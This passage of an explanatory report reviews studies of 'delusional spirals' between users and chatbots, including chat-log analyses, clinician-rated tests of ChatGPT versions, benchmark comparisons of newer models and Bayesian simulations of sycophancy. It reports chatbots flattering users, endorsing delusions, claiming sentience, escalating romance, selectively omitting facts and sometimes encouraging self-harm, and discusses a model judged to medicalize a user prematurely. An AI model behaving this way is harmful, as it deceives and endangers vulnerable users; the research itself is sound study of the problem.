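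## Chat transcripts and controlled tests of chatbots

Outsiders cannot read the conversations behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's percentages. Nineteen people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, or in some cases their relatives, have let researchers read theirs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from these conversations to learn what happens in a delusional spiral, a long conversation in which user and chatbot build on each other's statements until the user firmly believes something false. Other researchers have written psychotic messages themselves, sent them to chatbots and graded the replies.

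### What the 19 chat logs contain

Some of the 19 answered a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, the support group whose accounts Morrin's team studied. Journalists referred a few people whose stories they had already investigated. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Where they could identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o.

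The team read the logs and created 28 labels for behaviors in the messages, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the labels to every message. When people checked 560 messages, they agreed with the model 78 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters themselves. Agreement was much lower for some labels. For messages in which the chatbot exaggerated its abilities, the kappa was 0.08, barely better than chance.

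*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of nearly the same messages, found that users endorsed a delusion in 15.3 percent of their messages and chatbots in 28.6 percent of theirs. Chatbot replies are usually longer than the messages they answer, so each has more room for a delusional sentence. The higher rate also doesn't mean that the chatbots came up with the ideas. A language model labeled the messages, and human raters rejected the label for about a quarter of the chatbot messages and a third of the user messages that it had marked as delusional.

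Chatbots said or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages, and such messages appear in all but one of the logs. In 37.5 percent, they attributed grand importance to users or their ideas, for example by saying that an idea could become intellectual property worth billions. Moore and colleagues put the share of chatbot messages with any form of sycophancy at more than 70 percent in one passage and more than 80 percent in another. Both figures are hard to interpret because their definition of sycophancy includes summarizing what the user has just written, which chatbots also do in ordinary conversations.

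After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may keep people chatting, but people who are already attached to a chatbot are also likely to say so and stay longer. The chatbots did encourage the attachment. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

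Two researchers manually checked every message that the language model had marked as suicidal or violent. They kept 69 of the 81 marked suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked violent. After the suicidal messages, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. The paper's numbers for violence conflict. The main text gives 17 percent as the rate at which chatbots encouraged it, while a figure caption gives 33.3 percent for encouraging it and 16.7 percent for discouraging it. The main text probably reports the discouraging rate as the encouraging rate by mistake.

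The researchers studied only people whose conversations had turned into a spiral, so these percentages can't show how often long conversations do. They also can't show whether the chatbots treated these users unusually. Someone who sent a thousand messages about a screenplay might have received just as much praise and never believed any of it. Researchers would need to compare these logs with those of equally heavy users who stayed well. The 19 logs also came without diagnoses or medical outcomes, and only four people gave their age or sex, so readers can't tell whether these users had the drug use, lost sleep or earlier illness that complicate the published cases.

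### Did the chatbots lead or follow?

Mehta and colleagues used the order of the messages to test whether the chatbots merely echoed their users. Their statistical model estimates the odds that the next message will endorse a delusion, given the delusional messages before it. Each delusional message makes later ones more likely, but this effect fades with every turn. If it starts at strength β and fades at rate λ, its strength after t turns is β × e^(−λt). The researchers estimated β and λ separately for the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and the influence of each on its own later messages.

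| Influence | Starting strength (β) | Turns until half is left | Average strength across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on user's later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on chatbot's later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths are on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A user's delusional message has a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but only about 5 percent of that effect remains after two turns. A chatbot's delusional message keeps about 58 percent of its effect on the chatbot's own output after two turns. This makes sense, because once a chatbot has agreed that the user discovered faster-than-light travel, that agreement is part of the input for everything it writes next.

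When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs much worse. They take this as evidence that users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs. It is evidence of a pattern in time, which is weaker than evidence of cause. If a user is becoming manic over a night, each message will be wilder than the last whatever the chatbot replies, and a chatbot that elaborates on every message can appear to be leading the user.

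Labeling errors could produce the same illusion. The language model missed about a fifth of the delusional messages that users wrote. If it misses a user's vague hint but labels the chatbot's clearer restatement as delusional, the chatbot will appear to have introduced the idea. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for labeling errors and that only an experiment could establish causation. An experiment that deliberately reinforced someone's delusions for weeks would be unethical.

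### Matching logs with medical records

Neither analysis of the 19 logs includes when each person became ill, which is probably the first thing a psychiatrist would want to know. In January 2026, UCSF announced that several of its psychiatrists, including Karthik Sarma and Joe Pierre, would work with Stanford researchers to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. They planned to begin later that year, so the announcement describes aims but has no results.

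Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict an acute crisis. Companies could then restrict a user's access or, if the user is a child, alert the parents. Any such marker would have the same false-alarm problem as OpenAI's weekly count, but the consequences would be worse because a false alarm would cut off a user or frighten a family.

The project may be more useful for Sarma's chicken-and-egg problem of what happened first. Ms. A's doctors had her chat logs, but they were studying one patient. With many patients, researchers could check whether delusional messages usually appear before or after the first recorded symptoms, and whether they follow a change of medication. However, faint early symptoms often never reach a medical record, and some patients will have deleted their logs, as the 19-year-old's safety plan required.

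### Single messages, rated by clinicians

Researchers can send the same message to several chatbots and compare the answers, though they cannot change the replies Ms. A received. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) used a standard interview for people at risk of psychosis to write 79 prompts expressing symptoms such as suspiciousness, grandiosity and disorganized thinking. They matched these with 79 neutral prompts of similar length and wording.

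On August 28 and 29, 2025, the researchers entered all 158 prompts into three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying customers; GPT-4o, the previous default; and the free version, which needed no account. Two clinicians, working blind, rated each of the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio, psychotic against neutral prompts | Range compatible with chance variation |
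|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto | 9.1 | 4.2 to 21.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2 | 6.1 to 37.2 |
| Free version | 43.4 | 18.4 to 112.8 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 5 percent of neutral prompts got a reply that was less than completely appropriate. The odds would be 5 to 95, or about 0.05. An odds ratio of 43.4 would raise the odds to about 2.3, or a 70 percent chance. GPT-5 Auto's ratio of 9.1 would mean a 32 percent chance.

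In that example, 43 times the odds is only 14 times the chance. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) and the researchers' own preprint both make the contrast sound larger than it is by treating odds ratios as if they compared chances. The article says GPT-5 Auto gave less appropriate replies at nine times its rate for neutral prompts, and the preprint describes odds ratios as how many times "more likely" a bad reply was.

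The odds ratio also depends on how easy the neutral prompts were. Almost any chatbot can answer a harmless question acceptably, and even a good doctor would probably do better with the neutral prompts than with the psychotic ones. A high ratio shows that ChatGPT handled psychotic prompts much worse than neutral ones, but the ratio alone doesn't show what share of psychotic prompts got a bad reply, which is what matters for a patient.

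When the researchers analyzed all three versions together, GPT-5 Auto did better than the free version, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is unclear whether GPT-5 Auto did better than GPT-4o, because their ranges overlap almost entirely. In a news release, JAMA Network, the journal's publisher, noted that people at risk of psychosis may be disproportionately poor. If so, the people who most need a careful reply are the least likely to pay for the better version.

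An exploratory analysis found that prompts expressing grandiosity or disorganized communication drew inappropriate replies more often than prompts expressing delusions. Grandiosity may be harder to recognize as a sign of illness than a claim that neighbors are reading the user's thoughts, because many ChatGPT users say they have had a brilliant idea. Most of the delusions in the cases that the *Journal* described were grandiose.

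### OpenAI's update and an outside audit

OpenAI updated GPT-5 a few weeks after Shen's team tested it. In the same October 2025 post that gave the 0.07 percent estimate, OpenAI reported that mental-health clinicians found 39 percent fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations. On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 92 percent of the updated model's replies met the company's standards, compared with 27 percent for the version of GPT-5 released on August 15.

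These are OpenAI's findings about its own product, and the automated test showed a much larger improvement than the clinicians' review. Failures fell by 89 percent in the automated test, from 73 percent to 8 percent, but by only 39 percent in the clinicians' review. The two comparisons used different older models, which may explain part of the gap. But OpenAI also used the same guidelines to teach the model and to track its performance, and a model can get better at following a company's guidelines without improving as much in clinicians' judgment.

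The clinicians' figure is therefore more credible, though they agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 percent of replies. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so neither test shows how often the model fails in everyday use.

An outside audit probably detected the same update. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app and through the programming interface, which lets software send messages straight to a model. Most researchers test models through the programming interface because they can automate it, but ordinary users talk to the app. For each model and setting, the team ran 14 conversations of 20 turns on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and signs hidden in everyday noise. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user, with instructions to let itself be led into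 delusional thinking but not to start it. For the app, research assistants copied every message between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT by hand.

Two assistants then marked each instance of eight behaviors and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The scores below are average totals per reply.

| | GPT-4o, interface | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, interface | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All undesirable behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
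| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All desirable behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

In the app, GPT-5 scored less than a third as high as GPT-4o for undesirable behaviors. That is a large difference for 14 conversations with each model, and it is in the same direction as OpenAI's own results. However, the users were simulated, and the two assistants' scores were only moderately correlated (0.41 for individual behaviors).

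Kirgis and colleagues say GPT-5 still averages nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. Its score of 0.78 doesn't quite support this, because one strong instance counts as 3. If every instance were strong, 0.78 would mean about one instance in every four replies.

GPT-4o behaved far better in the app than through the programming interface. The app adds instructions and filters, and OpenAI had begun moving sensitive conversations from older models to safer ones, so some replies credited to GPT-4o in the app may have come from GPT-5. Other research that tests chatbots through the programming interface could therefore make them look considerably worse than the products people use or, as with GPT-5, slightly better.

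The two models also differed in when they suggested help. GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. GPT-5's suggestions could still fit the situation poorly. One simulated user wrote that they had called a crisis line, then that they were in an ambulance, then that they had reached the hospital, and the chatbot kept replying cheerfully.

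GPT-5's results reversed within two months. Spiral-Bench, an earlier benchmark, tested the model through the programming interface in mid-August 2025 and found about ten times as much undesirable behavior as desirable. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues found about ten times as much desirable behavior as undesirable. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, so the test had probably not become easier. OpenAI's post calls its updated model "gpt-5-oct-3", which suggests that the October audit began just as the new version arrived.

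### A month of worsening messages

Psychosis often develops over weeks, but a 20-turn chat can take just an hour. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, each representing one day. The imaginary user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. His messages begin with mildly strange experiences, move on to increasingly suspicious questions about technology and end with psychotic ideas that include the AI. Four psychology students rated whether each reply took his ideas at face value or treated them as possible signs of illness.

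Four models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5) took the ideas at face value for the whole month. GPT-4o first treated them as possible signs of illness on day 22, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on day 3. The two GPT-5.1 models never suggested taking a break from the chatbot, even after settling on a clinical explanation. Instead, they offered comfort and continued the conversation. The three Claude 4.5 models recommended a break on 23 to 28 of the 30 days.

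It is not obvious which is better. The researchers describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response as "premature medicalization", since by day 3 the user has reported little that is clearly psychotic. A person who is told to see a professional after mentioning an odd coincidence may switch to a more agreeable chatbot. Tests that only count delusional replies would give this response a perfect score.

Each model had only one conversation, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The script also never changes in response to the replies, so the user sends the same message on day 4 whether he received good advice or praise on day 3. The study can therefore show how models respond to someone getting worse, but not whether they make him worse.

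### Replaying real conversations

Most tests of this kind use invented users, as did one of the earliest, *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025). Invented users' messages are likely to be tidier than those of real users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead tested newer models on excerpts from 18 people's real conversations, drawn from the same collection as the 19 logs.

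They cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and selected 589 in which the original chatbot had clearly shown one of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. After replacing names and other identifying details, they gave the model being tested the real conversation up to each user message, including the original chatbot's replies. The model wrote one reply to each message. The researchers saved these replies for scoring but did not add them to the conversation, so the model received only the original history each time.

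GPT-5.1 then scored each reply from 0 to 10 for the behavior, and a reply counted if it reached a set cutoff. The score for each stretch was the percentage of its ten replies that counted, so three replies gave a score of 30 percent. The table shows three of the 16 behaviors for some of the models. High numbers are bad in the first two columns and good in the last.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Implied it was sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
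|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies (mostly GPT-4o) | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 57.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |

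Every newer model endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had, but so did GPT-4o when the researchers tested it again. They had picked these stretches of conversation because the original replies were bad, so new replies would usually look better even if the model hadn't changed. The second test also used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, without the app's instructions or its memory of earlier conversations. It is therefore fairer to compare the newer models with GPT-4o's 36.7 percent in the second row.

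By that standard, GPT-5.4 is a great improvement, the two Claude models are substantially better, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is about level with GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions considerably more often than GPT-4o did. A newer model is not necessarily safer, even when it comes from the same company. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4o but endorsed delusions in only 18.5 percent of its replies.

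A model that endorses few delusions can still fail in other ways. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, endorsed few delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm. A larger Qwen model frequently justified harmful replies in its written reasoning by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. This is hard to fix completely because some of the real conversations did start as fiction.

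The scoring model, GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 are both made by OpenAI, and a language model may rate replies more favorably when they resemble its own. This could exaggerate GPT-5.4's lead over Claude, but it is less likely to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, which is also an OpenAI model. The length of the conversations is a bigger concern. When the researchers included 350 more of the original messages before a stretch, the share of replies in which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. The scores in the table are therefore probably too favorable for the people the psychiatrists worry about, who talk to a chatbot all night.

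The newest models tested date from spring 2026. Companies have released newer ones since, and GPT-5 changed so much in two months that these scores are a poor guide to the chatbots in use in December 2026.

### From a bad reply to a changed belief

A reply that a grader marks as endorsing a delusion may not affect the user, who may ignore it, laugh at it or already be convinced. A good reply may not help either. Ms. A relapsed while using GPT-5, which gave her delusions little encouragement. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective.

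In *AI Psychosis: Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tried to measure chatbots' effect on users by simulating the users. They had a language model imitate 1,166 people who posted often in Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, using five posts from each person. These simulated users talked with GPT-5 and two small open models for 34 turns, and their language became steadily more like that of the forums. When the simulated users were based on people from forums about cooking or engineering, their language's resemblance to that of the paranoia and voice-hearing forums stayed stable or decreased.

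This is weak evidence about people because both sides of the conversation were language models. A model imitating a frightened person may play the part more intensely simply because the earlier messages suggest it. Some of the forums were also for depersonalization, a feeling of being detached from oneself that is not a delusion, so the score measures a broader range of distress than delusions alone.

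Experiments with real people have measured beliefs, though only harmless ones. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Participants told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, received another set of numbers and guessed again, for three rounds.

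The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the chatbot, all based on GPT-5.1. The first chose numbers that fitted the person's guess. If someone guessed "increases by 2", it might offer 8, 10, 12, which fit both the guess and the true rule, so the person would learn nothing. The second chose numbers that contradicted the guess, such as 2, 8, 14. The third ignored the guess and used a list of random even numbers. The fourth had instructions to flatter, and the fifth had no special instructions about choosing numbers.

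| Chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Flattered the participant | 11.8% |
| Confirmed the guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random numbers. The ordinary chatbot also inflated confidence about as much as the versions the researchers designed to be sycophantic. The researchers assigned people at random, so these results are evidence that a chatbot's choice of examples can make people surer of something false. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) reach a similar prediction mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

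But the false belief was about three numbers, the median participant finished in under six minutes, and nobody had any reason to care about the belief the next day. Other experiments that Batista and Griffiths summarize are a little closer to ordinary life. Rathje and colleagues found that short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. In both experiments, people preferred or trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep some flattery.

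Becoming more certain that one was right in an argument is very different from believing that one's dead brother is waiting inside ChatGPT. People with delusions also hold on to their beliefs when someone shows them they are wrong. These experiments did not test whether participants would do the same with their new certainty, though most people in the number puzzle presumably would not have.

Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, but they could test whether a chatbot can weaken delusions. They could recruit patients with psychosis who already use chatbots, give half of them a version designed to question unusual beliefs gently, and leave the other half with their current one. After some weeks, clinicians who did not know which version each patient was using could measure how firmly the patients held their delusions. Nobody would end up with a worse chatbot than before,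 unless the gentle questioning turned out to be harmful.

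## How a chatbot could strengthen a delusion, and the rival explanations

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the Danish psychiatrist whose team searched the Central Denmark records, suggested in August 2023 that chatbots might bring on delusions. ChatGPT had been out for nine months, and nobody had verified a case. In an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, he argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, creates a "cognitive dissonance" that could set off psychosis in people prone to it. The risk would be greater if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas, according to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025). Østergaard also thought the technology's complexity left room for paranoia, according to *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026). He imagined one patient who believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot,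 and another who believed he had devised a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet.

By August 2025, users, relatives and journalists had written to Østergaard about such cases, in which very long conversations ended in firmly held false beliefs. Dolan's headline reads "it appears he was right." Østergaard was right that cases would appear, but they don't confirm his explanation, which had also changed. In 2023 he attributed much of the risk to how lifelike and mysterious the machine seemed, but by 2025 he mainly suspected sycophancy. A patient who thinks spies are listening through ChatGPT fits the earlier explanation even if the chatbot never agrees with him.

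In his August 2025 thread on X, Keith Sakata described how agreement might do harm. The brain predicts what is going on, checks the prediction against reality and updates its beliefs. Sakata said psychosis happens when the updating fails, and that chatbots exploit this weakness. Someone who suspects the neighbors are talking about him might ask a friend, who says they were only discussing the trash collection. If he asks an agreeable chatbot instead, it may praise his instincts, and he will think he has checked his suspicion against reality.

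Sakata's account combines bad checks on a person's beliefs with a failure to update those beliefs. Either fault alone can leave someone with a false belief. Sycophancy explains the bad checks but not the failure to update, which is closer to what psychiatrists mean by a delusion.

### Why chatbots learn to agree

A language model first learns to predict the next words in an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually adjust it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score a sample of the model's replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

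Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technological folie à deux* that people who rate chatbot replies prefer information that fits their existing beliefs, and that agreement feels good in the short term whether or not it helps later. If raters score agreeable replies even slightly higher, a model trained on those ratings learns to agree, even though no developer intended it. The ratings are a proxy for qualities that are much harder to measure, such as whether a reply was accurate and good for the person. The researchers compare using this proxy to judging scholars by how often others cite them. They also describe a study in which training meant to make chatbots more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate false beliefs.

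OpenAI described how this went wrong in a GPT-4o update released on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company admitted that its changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check," Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it after users in a trial reacted favorably, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Such a trial is a poor way to catch sycophancy because a model that flatters people will tend to do well in it.

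OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode is good evidence that training on approval can make a chatbot more sycophantic, because the same model became noticeably more flattering after the update. But it doesn't isolate the effect of that training, since OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and thought the combination might have mattered. The update also can't account for most of the reported cases, which are spread over many months. GPT-4o was sycophantic before and after that week too, though less so.

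### How a few replies can raise a 1 percent belief

Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 percent chance that he has found a serious error in modern physics. The odds are 1 to 99. He explains the idea to a chatbot, which answers that he is onto something. Bayes' rule gives the odds he should now accept:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the idea is right ÷ chance of this reply if it is wrong)

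He assumes that the chatbot would encourage him 80 percent of the time if he were right and 20 percent of the time if he were wrong. Each encouraging reply then multiplies his estimated odds of being right by four.

| Encouraging replies | Odds that he is right | His belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| 2 | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 to 99 | 39% |
| 4 | 256 to 99 | 72% |
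| 5 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |
| 7 | 16,384 to 99 | 99% |

His arithmetic is correct, but he makes two false assumptions. He thinks encouragement is good evidence that he is right, but a sycophantic chatbot would encourage him either way. If it would encourage him 95 percent of the time when he is right and 90 percent when he is wrong, seven encouraging replies should raise his belief only from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. He also treats each reply as separate evidence, as though seven physicists had examined the idea independently. If the chatbot is only reacting to his own claim again, the later replies add no new evidence. Even with his generous figures of 80 and 20 percent, the first reply should have raised his belief to 4 percent and the rest should have left it there.

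Illness could make the man's confidence rise faster, because people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, which psychologists call jumping to conclusions. If he treated each reply as multiplying the odds by ten instead of four, he would be 91 percent confident after three replies.

### The model of a rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* turns this reasoning into a simulated conversation. Kartik Chandra and his colleagues imagine a user who is unsure which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round, the user voices one of the claims, with a probability proportional to how strongly she believes it. The chatbot then privately receives two pieces of evidence and picks something to report, and she updates her belief with Bayes' rule.

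An impartial chatbot reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, and may invent it. It has no goal of persuading her of any particular claim. Each piece of evidence is weak. It points to the truth only 60 percent of the time, so one report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she needs 12 more reports for the false claim than against it to become 99 percent sure of it, which the researchers counted as a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that is never sycophantic to one that always is.

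Hardly any users of the impartial chatbot spiraled, but half the users of the one that always flattered did, and the other half became sure of the truth. The outcome for these users depended on the opinions they happened to voice early, because each flattering reply made them more likely to voice the same opinion again. A chatbot that invented evidence at random also misled some users, but fewer, because its errors were unrelated to their beliefs.

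The researchers then tried two remedies. One made the chatbot report only true evidence, and the other warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic.

| | Unsuspecting user | Warned user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent evidence | More spirals than with an impartial chatbot once 10% of replies flatter; half of users spiral at 100% | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies flatter |
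| Chatbot reports only true evidence | Fewer spirals, but still an increase once 10% of replies flatter | Few spirals, but an increase once 20% of replies flatter |

Truthfulness doesn't solve the problem because a chatbot can still mention some truths and omit others. Suppose the day's news includes a large study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and a child who had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If a parent is worried about vaccines, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot would mention the child and leave out the study.

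Warnings worked best against the most blatant flattery. When the chatbot flattered in 60 percent of replies or more, the warned user increasingly noticed and stopped trusting it. She was easier to fool when it flattered only some of the time, because she still took its other replies seriously. The chatbot fooled her more often by selecting which true facts to present than by inventing evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

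The results for warned users are less alarming than the paper's title suggests. If a user starts at even odds and accurately understands how chatbots behave, including how unsure she should be about this one, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of the false claim to about one in 99. That limit applies to the average over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The large effects occur with the unsuspecting user, who reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues reply, correctly, that even a slight increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

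Real users may also do worse than the warned user in the simulation. Chat transcripts show that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two men whose delusional conversations *The New York Times* reported on, came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusions kept getting worse. In other research the paper cites, some people who noticed the flattery became skeptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

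### What the model leaves out

The simulated user starts at 50 percent, while the man in the physics example starts at 1 percent. Under the model's rules, someone who gives an idea a 1 percent chance voices it in only about one message in 100. A sycophantic chatbot would confirm the sensible view in reply to nearly all the others, and would almost always talk that person out of the idea. The man reaches 99 percent only because he keeps asking about the same thing.

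Batista and Griffiths, who ran the number puzzle, also analyzed a slightly different chatbot, one that produces examples as if the user's current guess were true. They proved that such a chatbot leaves the average belief across many users unchanged, although each user grows more certain of something. If there are only two possibilities and everyone starts with a 1 percent belief in the false one, about one person in 100 ends up sure of it. That proportion follows directly from the assumed starting belief, so it doesn't explain why only a few people spiral.

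Neither model therefore explains why someone would return to an unlikely idea again and again, as Ms. A did all night. Grief or the beginning of a manic episode could explain it. Because neither model includes grief, mood or sleep, both may leave out the illness itself.

The simulated user would also recover too easily. Once she was 99 percent sure of the false claim, an impartial chatbot would bring her back to 50 percent in about 60 replies. The model can explain how a person forms a false belief, but not why she keeps it after her family, her doctors and a newer chatbot have all contradicted it.

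The simulation also models only a choice between two claims, whereas a chatbot can add to a story. Stein-Erik Soelberg asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Augustin and colleagues argue that flattery alone can't explain replies like this, because the chatbot built new material from the user's history and fears. They propose that sycophancy, personalized invention and a tendency to copy the user's wording combine to produce an "amplification spiral." They call this a hypothesis and acknowledge that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

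Dohnány and colleagues simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played a chatbot. Across 300 ten-turn conversations about an upsetting event at work, each side's paranoia increased the other's. But the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and the users were simulated, so the result is better evidence about chatbots than about people.

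### Shared delusion, monomania and television

Dohnány's title refers to folie à deux, or "madness of two," a rare condition in which one person takes on another's delusion. In *How AI Chatbot Use Can Cause "Digital Folie à Deux"* (2026), a column reposted by QOSHE, Joe Pierre recalls a woman with schizophrenia who came into hospital with her 10-year-old son. The boy repeated her paranoid beliefs but had no real symptoms of his own. He saw few other people and trusted what she told him. The traditional treatment is to separate the impressionable person from the one who is ill.

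The comparison captures how two sides can build up a belief when nobody else is there to question it, but it fails on the question of which side is ill. A chatbot has no beliefs to pass on, and Pierre sees no clear leader in the logs he has read. Separating the user from the chatbot should be enough if the user is like the boy, but a user who is like the mother will still have her delusions afterwards. Ms. A's second episode, in which the chatbot gave her little encouragement, looks more like the mother's position, though she had been ill before.

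Adrian Preda's comparison with monomania concerns the form of the illness rather than its cause. The French psychiatrist Jean-Étienne Esquirol described monomania in 1819 as a condition between depression and mania. The patient fixes on a single subject, as in depression, but is excited and has grand ideas about it, as in mania. In ordinary mania, by contrast, thoughts race from one topic to the next. In the podcast *Psych News Special Report*, AI-generated voices discussing an article by Preda describe the fixed idea as the chatbot and the story built around it.

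Some patients fit this description, but Ms. A was talking fast and jumping between ideas when she reached the hospital. Preda's own list of symptoms includes disorganized thinking, which is hard to reconcile with a mind fixed on one subject. His definition of the syndrome also requires heavy chatbot use before the symptoms. Doctors who apply this definition will only find cases in that order, so those cases aren't evidence that the chatbot use came first.

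The oldest comparison is with delusions about machines. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* says that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century. But as Ms. A's doctors pointed out, a television doesn't reply. An announcer reads the same news to every viewer, so a patient who hears a private message in it has to supply all the hidden meaning. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* treats chatbots as a continuation of this pattern, but accepts that a fluent, responsive system makes it easier to see intention behind the words.

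### Heavy chatbot use as an early symptom

Karthik Sarma's example of a patient who showers a lot when manic shows why it is a mistake to assume that whatever comes first is the cause. Someone becoming manic may want to talk late at night, when friends are asleep but a chatbot is still available. A sudden rise in chatbot use would therefore be expected even if the chatbot had no effect on the illness.

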